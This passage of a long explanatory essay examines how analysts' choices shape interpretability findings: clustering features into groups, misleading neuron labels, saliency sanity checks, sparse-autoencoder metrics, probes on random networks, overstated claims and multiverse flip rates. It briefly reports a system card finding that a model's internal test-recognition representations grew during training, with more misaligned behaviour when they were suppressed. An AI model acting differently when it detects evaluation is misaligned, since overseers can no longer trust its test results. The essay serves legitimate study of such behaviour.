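If the input similarity is 0.9 and the output similarity is 0.1, an ordinary average gives 0.5, but the harmonic mean gives 0.18. Two neurons that both respond to "Dallas" but push "Austin" in opposite directions get a similarity of zero, so they are unlikely to end up in one group, where their effects would cancel out.

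A clustering algorithm then forms the groups, but the analyst chooses how many. Arora and colleagues used 64 for questions about state capitals and 20 for a set of prompts about medication. They also chose the formula, after comparing several options on how coherent the groups are, how even their sizes are, and how rarely they mix neurons with opposite effects. They settled on the harmonic mean, although an analyst who cared only about coherence would have chosen differently. With 64 groups, another option had a silhouette score of 0.27, compared with 0.19 for the harmonic mean, but it produced uneven groups and mixed opposite effects more often.

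ADAG describes each group using an explainer and a scorer, like the systems that label single features, and keeps the description from which the scorer best predicts the group's profile. Arora and colleagues compared the best of 20 machine descriptions with those of one expert on eight groups that people had made by hand for the Dallas prompt. On inputs, the average correlation between predicted and actual profiles was 0.774 for the machine and 0.779 for the expert. On outputs, it was 0.812 for the machine and 0.648 for the expert. The expert did not have 20 attempts, and the model that picked the best machine description also scored the comparison. A fairer test would give the machine and the expert one attempt each, or score the machine's best description on prompts not used to select it.

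The groups do affect the model. Removing the one called "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. The names are less reliable in the medication experiment, where an impatient user with five leftover pills asks what to do and the model sometimes recommends taking them all. The researchers removed each group or doubled its activity and counted harmful replies:

| Name of group | Harmful replies when removed | Harmful replies when doubled |
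|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28% | 28% |
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group behaves as its name suggests, since removing a safety mechanism should make harmful replies more common. But removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful replies, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. Across variants of the prompt, harmful replies were less common when "medication safety deflection" contributed more strongly, as its name implies, so this correlation conflicts with the result of removing the group. The names summarise what activates a group and how it affects the next word, which may not predict its effect on a whole reply. The paper also uses two names for one group, "urgent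 medication reminders" and "medical pronouns".

### Letting a language model group the features

Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group features. The model first describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the words it promotes. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the others in batches, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a dense one.

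The prompts contain many of the decisions a human annotator would make. They limit names to five words, keep "Texas" separate from "say Texas", and exclude most features for grammar and punctuation, along with groups that have no clear connection to the question or the answer. Writing these rules down lets others inspect and reuse them, but the model must still judge what phrases such as "no clear connection" mean in each case.

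GPT-5 mini's input also includes the original prompt and the studied model's three most likely next words. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, GPT-5 mini can infer from the prompt alone that there should be a step for Texas. The instructions require group names to come from the feature descriptions, which reduces the risk that GPT-5 mini bases them on the prompt but doesn't remove it.

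The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the third, the graph contained no such features. Suppressing the groups it found made the right answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so the groups do affect the model's answers. However, these questions are an easy case because the expected step has an obvious name.

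Patel and colleagues also compared their automated groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs, limiting the method to the 50 most influential features so that the groups would have similar sizes. In the first test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It was right 80.8% of the time for the automated groups and 66.6% for the human-made ones. In the second test, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated features in the group, and it scored 81.7% for the automated groups and 81.8% for the human-made ones.

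The first test favours the automated method because it evaluates groups on the same written feature descriptions that the method used to form them. A human annotator may group features by properties that the descriptions do not mention, such as their position in the graph or their edges. The second test is a better comparison because it uses the texts themselves, and it shows no advantage for either side.

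Addition problems show that neither test measures whether the groups explain anything. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. Patel and colleagues applied their method to about 200 additions. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most had names like "plus signs" or "digit tokens", and one was called "year digits". In a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87% on the first test and 70% on the second.

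These groups are coherent, because features for plus signs belong together, but they don't show how the model adds. The method uses only descriptions of individual features and ignores their layers, positions in the prompt and the edges between them, so it can easily miss a mechanism that depends on how features interact. An analyst who didn't already know about the two paths couldn't tell from the scores that the groups had missed them.

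When annotation takes little effort, it is also easy to search many graphs and report only a few. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting they were, read the top ten and presented two. In one, the sentence was about a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the sentence never mentions water, which the researchers take as a sign that the model was planning to name a river. But the North Fork is a plausible name for a river that a road might follow, so the features could also reflect what the model had already inferred from the sentence. Such a search can suggest hypotheses, but two selected graphs can't show how often the model plans ahead.

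### Whether a second run gives the same groups

Each of these methods could give different groups if someone reran it with equally reasonable settings. Probe prompting gives the same result every time with the same probes, but a different language model could write different probes. Birardi and Paulo acknowledge that they did not test how sensitive the groups are to the thresholds. Arora and colleagues compared the quality of clusterings with 16 and 64 groups, but their main results do not show whether repeated clusterings put the same neurons together.

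Patel and colleagues had three language models score their groups, and all three scored the automated groups higher than the human ones on the first test. This shows that the scores don't depend much on which model does the scoring. But only GPT-5 mini made the automated groups, and the researchers do not report how similar two groupings of the same graph would be.

Haklay and colleagues come closest to an answer. They made fifteen groupings of each circuit, and the scores varied substantially. For acronyms, the silhouette score averaged −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.17. However, the variation in scores doesn't measure how much the groupings disagree, because two runs can get the same score with different groups.

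An analyst could test reproducibility directly by running the method twice on the same graph and counting how often both runs group the same two features together. The language-model method costs about 5 cents per small graph, so 20 runs would cost about a dollar. Some of the runs should use a model from another company, since runs of one model share its biases.

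## How judgement biases the written record of a model's behaviour

Several choices that analysts make cause errors that repeating the analysis does not reveal. These errors mostly bias the written record towards a tidy account of the model's behaviour in familiar human terms. That account then appears in papers and official documents, whose readers often see only the conclusion.

### Showing the examples that fit

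An analyst who labels a neuron usually reads the few texts that activate it most, which can be misleading. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran BERT, an early language model from Google, on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. They then read the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the last layer. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each collection.

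| Collection | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most |
|---|---|
| Quora questions | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | Sentences that begin with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940" |
| Novels | A character takes an object out of a pocket or briefcase |

An analyst who had only the Quora questions would have labelled the neuron "song titles" and found plenty of examples to publish with the label.

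Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated one of 25 neurons, and others contained the sentences that most activated one of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Another 29 sets contained randomly chosen sentences. The annotators did not know which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. They therefore rarely saw patterns in random sentences, but arbitrary directions looked as meaningful to them as neurons.

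The 14% also depends on having two annotators. In another 38% of the random sets, one annotator saw a pattern and the other did not, so a single analyst would have found a pattern in about a third of all the random sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and resemble one another. Their resemblance therefore does not show what the direction represents. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the neighbours differ between collections.

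Some of a neuron's meaning carries over between the novels and the Wikipedia passages. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity rose. It did for 27.0% of word–neuron pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages. The trend ran in the same direction in both for 5.9% of pairs, about twice the 3.1% expected if the two collections were unrelated. A label based on one collection can therefore be partly right, but most of the pattern it describes may be specific to that collection.

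Using varied text reduces the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because each neuron's strongest examples come from at least two parts of the Pile, a large, varied collection of text. It also studies only neurons that promote a particular next word, which leaves less room for interpretation. But it concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron is most active in only one kind of text.

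Analysts also select which results to publish. Patel and colleagues, for example, presented two of 1,000 annotated graphs. Readers can use a random sample to estimate how many components are easy to interpret, whereas hand-picked examples show only that some are. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which describes a model designed to be interpretable, manually inspects 20 randomly sampled neurons.

### Maps that look right for untrained models

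An explanation can also look convincing when it has little to do with what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this for saliency maps, which display an attribution by highlighting the most important pixels in an image.

The first test replaces a trained model's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back to the input. The second trains a new model on images with shuffled labels. That model can memorise its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones. If a map depends on what the model learned, it should change considerably in both tests.

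Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights broader regions of an image, passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each step, gave almost the same map after the researchers randomised the model's weights. A developer who used it to find out why a model was broken would see nearly the same map for a working model.

Integrated gradients gave a more confusing result. After several stages of randomisation, its map still showed the outline of a bird. The ranking of pixels by the size of their scores also stayed similar, but taking into account whether each score was positive or negative reduced the correlation with the original map to about zero.

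The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline. Suppose an image shows a white digit (pixel value 1) on a black background (pixel value 0), and the baseline is black. If two of the digit's pixels have average gradients of 0.7 and −0.4 in a randomised model, their scores are also 0.7 and −0.4. Every background pixel matches the baseline, so it scores zero whatever its gradient. If the analyst displays only the size of the scores, the map shows a digit even though the model cannot recognise digits.

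Adebayo and colleagues also found that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using the model or its training data. People recognise the outlined object and expect the model to have used it, so judging maps by eye favours methods that trace outlines.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome of the randomisation tests depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, maps for very different models may all highlight it. The researchers therefore built images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the relevant object and gave a visibly different map for a random model. Failing the original test is thus a weaker reason to reject a method than it first seemed. Visual inspection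 is no safer, though, since an analyst with ordinary photographs still can't tell whether a plausible map depends on the model.

### Good labels for random networks

Scoring feature labels automatically avoids judging by eye, but the scores can be high even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. Some of the copies kept the trained embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each token at the input. As a control, they fed a trained model new random numbers every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

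For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, random versions scored noticeably lower than trained ones, so the metric does sometimes reflect training.

A random network can do well because it still processes the same word in much the same way each time. An SAE can then find a feature that responds to "bank", and the label "the word 'bank'" will predict the feature's activity very well. The label is accurate, but the feature reflects the input text rather than anything the model learned.

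Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they counted the distinct tokens that activate each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, they still responded to only one or a few. The researchers stress that SAEs may well capture more in trained models, but they object to treating an average label score as proof of it.

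In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, keeping the language model trained and restricting what the SAE could learn. One version had fixed random directions for its features, and another had fixed random weights for detecting them. In a third, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted changes to the model's knowledge, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

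Each version of these SAEs trained some of its parts, so none was entirely random. In the third, a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room to learn. The similar scores therefore show that an SAE can score well without learning its features freely, not that trained features are meaningless.

The same researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four types of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the data's variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If SAEs for real models behave similarly, a catalogue of their features will overrepresent what the model does often, and an analyst looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour could wrongly conclude that the model has no feature for it.

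Researchers still use label scores as evidence of interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* reports an average score of 0.866 for 100 neurons in its model, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width and 0.5 for guessing. This is good evidence that the design makes neurons easier to describe. Scoring an untrained model with the same design would show how much of the 0.866 comes from training.

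### Reading a property out of random activity

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately run many tests without correcting for how many they ran. With a 5% significance threshold, 200 tests on pure noise give about ten false positives, and an analyst who reports only those ten will seem to have found a real effect.

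The paper reproduces this with a BERT model whose weights are all random. Some of the model's activations correlated significantly, at the usual 5% level, with whether a film review was positive or negative. A probe, which is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, also did better than guessing.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance correlations, but the probe still succeeds. The paper therefore compared probes trained on real models against two baselines: guessing, and probes trained on 100 randomised versions of each model.

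| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | BERT | Every layer better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Every layer better | Only middle layers significantly better |
| Location of a named place | Pythia-160M | Much better, even for the embeddings | Final layers significantly better |

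Probes can succeed on a random network because the input already contains much of the answer. A review with the word "terrible" is probably negative, and the word can still be detected in the activations when the weights are random. The trained embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of places. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, so most of the geographic information was present before the layers processed the input.

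An analyst who compared the sentiment probe's accuracy only with guessing could write that BERT computes sentiment in a particular layer, and the accuracy would seem to support that claim. The comparison with random versions of BERT removes this support but does not prove the claim false. BERT's advantage over the random versions grew in later layers, and a larger experiment might have found it significant.

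### Describing a correlation as a mechanism

Even a probe that clearly beats every random network shows only that the activations contain information, which the model may never use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, studied how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. They sorted methods and wording into three levels, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing, intervening and reasoning about what would have happened.

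| Level | Typical evidence | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probes, texts that activate a feature | "predicts", "correlates with" |
| 2. Intervention | Ablation, activation patching | "affects", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Mechanism | Tests that a component is necessary or unique | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and assigned each claim a level for its method and a level for its wording. A claim's gap is the wording's level minus the method's level, or zero if the wording is no stronger than the evidence. For example, the gap is one when a paper patches a few attention heads and calls them "the circuit". The researchers wrote the definitions, reviewed worked examples and arranged checks of 43 claims against the original papers.

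Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had a gap. Most of these were one level too strong, typically because a paper described the result of an intervention as a mechanism. Only 12.4% described a correlation as a mechanism. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of gaps, at 64%. Claims in abstracts were no more likely to have a gap than claims elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the strong wording.

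If a report says researchers have found "the circuit" rather than "a circuit" for refusing harmful requests, a reader may assume that the model will refuse as long as that circuit is intact, or that no other part can produce a refusal. Patching does not establish either, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small show that other components can take over.

The 53.5% itself depends on analyst choices. Seven language models repeated the coding with the same instructions. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.66 for the method's level, but 0.56 for both the wording's level and the gap, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. All seven gave the same level to the wording of only 34.4% of claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 itself found a gap in 41.9% of claims when it worked from a fixed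 prompt instead of an interactive session.

Joshi and colleagues recoded 12 claims whose gap depended only on conventional phrases, and give a robust range of 47% to 54% on that basis. The range across models is much wider and is probably a better guide to the uncertainty.

The coding rules also raise the figure. They count "may encode" as "encodes", although a careful author might choose "may encode" because the evidence is limited. The coding instructions also classify "encodes" as a claim about mechanism, while the paper's checklist for other researchers classifies it as a claim about association. A probing paper that says a layer "encodes" grammar would therefore have no gap under the checklist but the largest possible gap under the coding instructions.

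The gap score records every understatement as zero, so it cannot show whether papers overstate more than they understate. Each model's averages allow a rough check. GPT-5.2 gave methods an average level of 1.62 and wordings 2.12, a difference of 0.50. Its average gap was 0.63, so understatement must have averaged 0.13. For the other six models, the same calculation gives 0.04 or less. The mismatch is therefore almost entirely overstatement, whichever model does the coding. This is partly because the instructions given to all seven models put common verbs such as "represents" at the top level.

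A strongly worded finding can still be correct. One of the papers used to calibrate the coding claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, which went beyond what its method could show, but several groups have since replicated its findings. Joshi and colleagues' figure measures the risk that someone who reads only the claim will believe more than the experiment showed, and they ask readers not to cite it as evidence that the field's results are unreliable.

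### From a finding to an official document

That risk grows when other documents repeat a paper's finding, because a name is easier to copy than its qualifications. For example, a compliance report could call head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head without mentioning that it often attends mainly to other tokens.

Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to include certain information in their technical documentation, including the system's general logic, the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the testing procedures and metrics, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Providers must also assess which technical measures would help organisations using the system interpret its output.

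These items concern how the provider designed and tested the system. None specifically requires the provider to state the baseline for an attribution it includes, or to say how many other features it examined if it includes a labelled one. A provider could describe the model's design choices in full and leave out the choices behind the explanation.

Article 86 lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation relies on the system for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment.

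The main factors in a bank's explanation for rejecting a loan applicant can depend on which baseline the bank chooses. The applicant would not be able to tell that another, equally clear explanation existed. The bank also has an interest in which explanation it gives, since some reasons are easier to defend than others.

The high-risk duties, including the technical documentation, do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

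Some developers already publish internal evidence voluntarily in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that internal representations related to recognising a test grew stronger during training. When the company's researchers suppressed such representations, misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests.

The suppression experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on the model, but it does not show that they labelled the representations correctly. A representation of implausible stories in general would also be active in artificial test scenarios, and suppressing it might have the same effect. Outsiders cannot check the labels because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. They depend on what the company discloses about how its researchers chose and labelled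 the representations, what else activates them, and what happens when the researchers suppress unrelated ones.

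## Measuring how far a conclusion depends on the analyst

Researchers can measure how much a conclusion depends on the analyst in two ways. In a many-analyst study, several analysts work on the same material without seeing one another's results, and the organisers compare their conclusions. In a multiverse analysis, one analyst repeats the analysis with every defensible combination of choices and reports how often the conclusion changes. A many-analyst study needs many skilled people, but it also captures choices that nobody thought to list, such as how to read an ambiguous pattern. A multiverse analysis needs only one person but misses those unlisted choices.

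### Giving many analysts the same data

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Their dataset covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had played under during their careers. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

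The project ran in four main steps:

1. Each team chose its own method, analysed the data without seeing the others' work, and submitted its method and result.
2. The organisers removed the results from these submissions, and the teams rated one another's methods.
3. Each team revised its analysis if it wished and submitted a final report.
4. The teams read all the reports and discussed them.

Hiding the results in the second step meant that nobody could favour a method because it gave the expected answer.

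Twenty-nine teams finished, with 61 analysts in total. The organisers converted every result to an odds ratio, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with very dark skin as for those with very light skin. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or height.

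The range of estimates makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The two highest estimates were very imprecise (the confidence interval for one ran from 0.11 to 78.66), and the other 27 were between 0.89 and 1.71. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The teams mostly disagreed about whether the evidence was strong enough to show an effect, which still matters to a reader who sees only one team's paper.

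Estimates varied about as much among the nine teams with the most statistical expertise as among the rest, and 78% of those nine teams found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the others. Teams whose methods were rated highly by their peers had a median estimate of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for teams with lower ratings. The team leaders' initial beliefs were only weakly correlated with their teams' results (0.14), although with 29 teams the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.49.

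The final reports were not fully independent. During the discussion, one team leader noticed that controlling for a player's league and club might explain some of the non-significant results. The organisers asked the ten teams that had controlled for these variables to rerun their analyses without them, and let the teams change their final models. A stricter count would use the first submissions.

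Researchers may also choose unusually contentious questions for such projects. To avoid this, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts test one claim from each (*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original paper.

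The figure of 34 depends on the number of analysts. If each analyst independently had a 74% chance of agreeing with the paper, five would all agree 22% of the time, and ten would all agree 5% of the time. The share of individual analysts who agree is therefore easier to compare between projects than the share of unanimous verdicts.

These analysts had read the paper, so they knew the original analysis. This may have drawn them towards its answer or encouraged them to find something new. Aczel and colleagues accepted the risk because many papers mix the theory with the analysis, so hiding the analysis could also have hidden what the claim meant.

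Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration (fixing the analysis plan in advance) to do little to reduce the spread. It stops an analyst from choosing a method because of its result, but another analyst could register a different plan and reach a different conclusion.

### The missing study of AI explanations

A limited search found no study in which independent human analysts, working blind, each explained the same behaviour of the same AI model, though one may exist. The closest studies it found all lack an important part of this design.

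The two peer-reviewed papers with conflicting accounts of the same mechanism are one such case. According to Lan and colleagues, both papers were partly right, but their methods made it impossible to compare the results directly. Nobody planned this as a test of agreement, and the papers came out a year apart, so the second team could have read the first team's answer. Conflicts also attract more attention than agreement does, so they cannot show how often analysts disagree.

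For the naming of features, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Four people and two AI models each described the same 100 randomly chosen features, based on sets of four generated images, without knowing which method had produced the images. However, the researchers wanted to compare the methods, so the raters didn't choose the features or the evidence. The measure of agreement also gives less weight to raters who found the images unclear, which probably makes the descriptions look more alike than they were. Similarly, the three experts who tested DECODE judged ready-made descriptions instead of producing explanations from scratch.

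AI systems can replace the human analysts at little cost. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* applied them to three datasets, including the one on red cards, and separate runs frequently reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis. But these systems analysed ordinary data, not the internals of a model. Their disagreement also does not show how much human experts would disagree.

A study with human analysts would be straightforward to design. The organisers would give every analyst the same model, prompts and question, but no earlier explanation. The analysts would need to answer in a fixed format, for example by choosing whether the main components lie in early, middle or late layers. If they answered in free text, someone would have to judge whether two explanations match, which would add another analyst's judgement to the measurement.

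Recruiting enough analysts would be harder. Suppose 70% of competent analysts would answer "early layers". Five analysts chosen at random would all give that answer 17% of the time, so a unanimous panel of five does not rule out a large minority who disagree. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, Silberzahn and colleagues recommend a multiverse analysis or a specification curve to researchers who cannot recruit many analysts.

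### Running every defensible specification

Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis in 2016. The analyst lists the decisions and the reasonable options for each, then runs every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) gives an example in which five decisions with four options each produce 4^5 = 1,024 combinations.

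If there are too many specifications to run, the analyst can run a sample. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) describes algorithms that estimate the spread of results, and the influence of each decision, before the full multiverse analysis finishes. A simple random sample can also be enough. If 41% of all specifications support a conclusion, a random sample of 400 will usually give an estimate within about five percentage points of that figure.

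A specification curve shows the specifications in order of their results, with a panel underneath marking which options each one used. If all the results at one end share an option, that option probably matters. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) reports that many researchers instead fit a regression that predicts the result from the options and treat its coefficients as measures of influence. This can mislead if the regression fits poorly, for example because an ablation method matters only in combination with one metric. A more direct method is to fix one decision and see how much of the disagreement remains.

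For circuits, the analyst can also examine each edge separately. *CIRCUS* (2026) measures how often each edge appears across a set of configurations and sorts the edges into a stable core, a group that depends on the settings, and noise. An edge found in 95 of 100 configurations is safer to report than one found in 20. The frequencies apply only to the configurations chosen. The experiments covered only short factual prompts in models with one to two billion parameters.

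### The flip rate and the modal share

A written conclusion such as "mostly early layers" is a category, so the analyst cannot summarise the spread with an average. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random lead to different conclusions:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of specifications, n_c is the number that led to conclusion c, and the sum runs over all conclusions. The modal share is the proportion of specifications that led to the most common conclusion.

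Suppose an analyst runs ten specifications. Five point to early layers, three to late layers and two to middle layers. The sum is 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 10 × 9 = 90, so F = 1 − 28/90 = 0.69. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since 31 of the 45 pairs disagree and 31/45 = 0.69. The modal share is 5/10 = 0.5.

The two measures are worth reporting together, because the modal share ignores how the remaining specifications divide.

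| Split of ten specifications | Modal share | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |

The same formula works for many-analyst studies. In the red-card project, the teams split 20 to 9 on statistical significance, which gives a modal share of 0.69 and a flip rate of 0.44. Two of these teams drawn at random would disagree almost half the time.

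Both measures depend on how finely the conclusions are divided. An analyst who distinguishes twelve layers will find more disagreement than one who only distinguishes early layers from late ones. A low flip rate is only impressive if the statement is specific, since one as vague as "the model uses its layers" would never flip.

### Mahale's multiverse of circuits

In August 2026, Mahale introduced the flip rate for explanations of AI models in the experiment with GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

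The table lists the seven choices and the flip rate that remains if all analysts agree on one of them.

| Choice | Options | Flip rate if analysts agree on it |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 | 0.594 |
| Ablation method | 7 | 0.701 |
| Objective for finding the circuit | 7, of which 6 ran | 0.702 |
| Cut-off | 3 | 0.707 |
| Contrasting input | 4 | 0.709 |
| Version of the prompt | 2 | 0.723 |
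| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 0.731 |

Five of the ablation methods use a contrasting input and two do not, which gives 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. The full plan had 18,480 specifications, but one of the seven objectives crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840.

Mahale then used a fixed rule, written as code, to turn each circuit into a statement modelled on the documentation that the EU's AI Act will require. The statement lists the layers that contain most of the circuit and describes the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many components it has. Mahale did not use a language model for this step, because variation in its output would have been mixed up with the variation between circuits.

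The 7,561 specifications that produced a circuit led to nine statements:

| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The flip rate was 0.732. With nine statements, it could not have been much higher than 0.889, the value for an even split. Ten other ways of dividing or omitting the size categories gave flip rates between 0.57 and 0.77, so the categories do not explain the result.

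Agreeing on a metric lowers the flip rate most, but only to 0.594. Mahale's counts imply that 77% of the pairs with a shared metric used the same one of the four, comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output changes when the analyst removes the circuit. The flip rate could therefore be quite different for analysts who agreed on another metric.

The combination of ablation method and contrasting input accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, and the metric for less than 1%. A different choice changed the written statements most, so a standards body that compared only the circuits would standardise the ablation method and barely improve agreement between the statements.

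Using a different sample of prompts hardly mattered, although Méloux and colleagues found that resampling prompts changes many of a circuit's edges. A broad statement about layers can still hold when the edges change. Comparing such statements is also fairer than comparing edges because, as Bayat Makou and colleagues replied, structurally different circuits can share a mechanism.

The study has serious limits. It is a single-author preprint on one small model and one task, and it relies on one software library. Mahale planned to repeat it on Pythia-160M and promised to publish the outcome whatever it was, but no revision with those results has turned up.

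No circuit met the cut-off in 52.3% of the specifications. This happened in 0.3% of the specifications that used comprehensiveness, but in 63% to 78% of those that used the other three metrics. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the usable results instead of the planned 25%. The most common statement made up 41.1% of these usable results, but a different statement could be the most common in a set more balanced across the metrics.

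Mahale also calls the flip rate a lower bound because the library omits some published methods. This does not follow, since adding the omitted methods would lower the flip rate if most of them supported the most common statement.

### How circuit size affects the result

The settings also determine a circuit's size, and Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Comparing only circuits of the same size lowers the flip rate from 0.732 to 0.275, a larger drop than comparing only circuits that match on any single choice.

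Circuit size also affects the comparison with random circuits. With all sizes pooled, random circuits had a flip rate of 0.677, which made the real ones look less consistent than chance. This is misleading because a random circuit of 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the model and always yields the same statement. With size held fixed, the flip rate was 0.423 for random circuits and 0.275 for real ones, so the search does find something consistent.

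The flip rate of 0.275 has a similar problem, because it understates the disagreement that analysts should expect from small circuits, which are the most useful kind of explanation. The real circuits with 10,000 edges all gave one statement, as did all those with 5,000. But Mahale's figures for each size imply a flip rate of 0.455 for pairs of same-sized circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer.

Much of the contradiction between early and late layers also comes from differences in circuit size. Judging by the counts, two thirds of the "early, distributed" statements came from circuits with 10,000 edges, which is 31% of all the edges in the model, and most of the "late, sparse" statements came from circuits with only 10. Both descriptions could be true of the same model if its few strongest edges are late and its many weaker ones are early. It would then be a mistake to treat either one as describing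 where the whole mechanism is.

Circuit size does not explain all of the disagreement about layers. When the circuits are the same size, the flip rate for statements that name only the layers is still 0.271.

### A criterion for filing a statement

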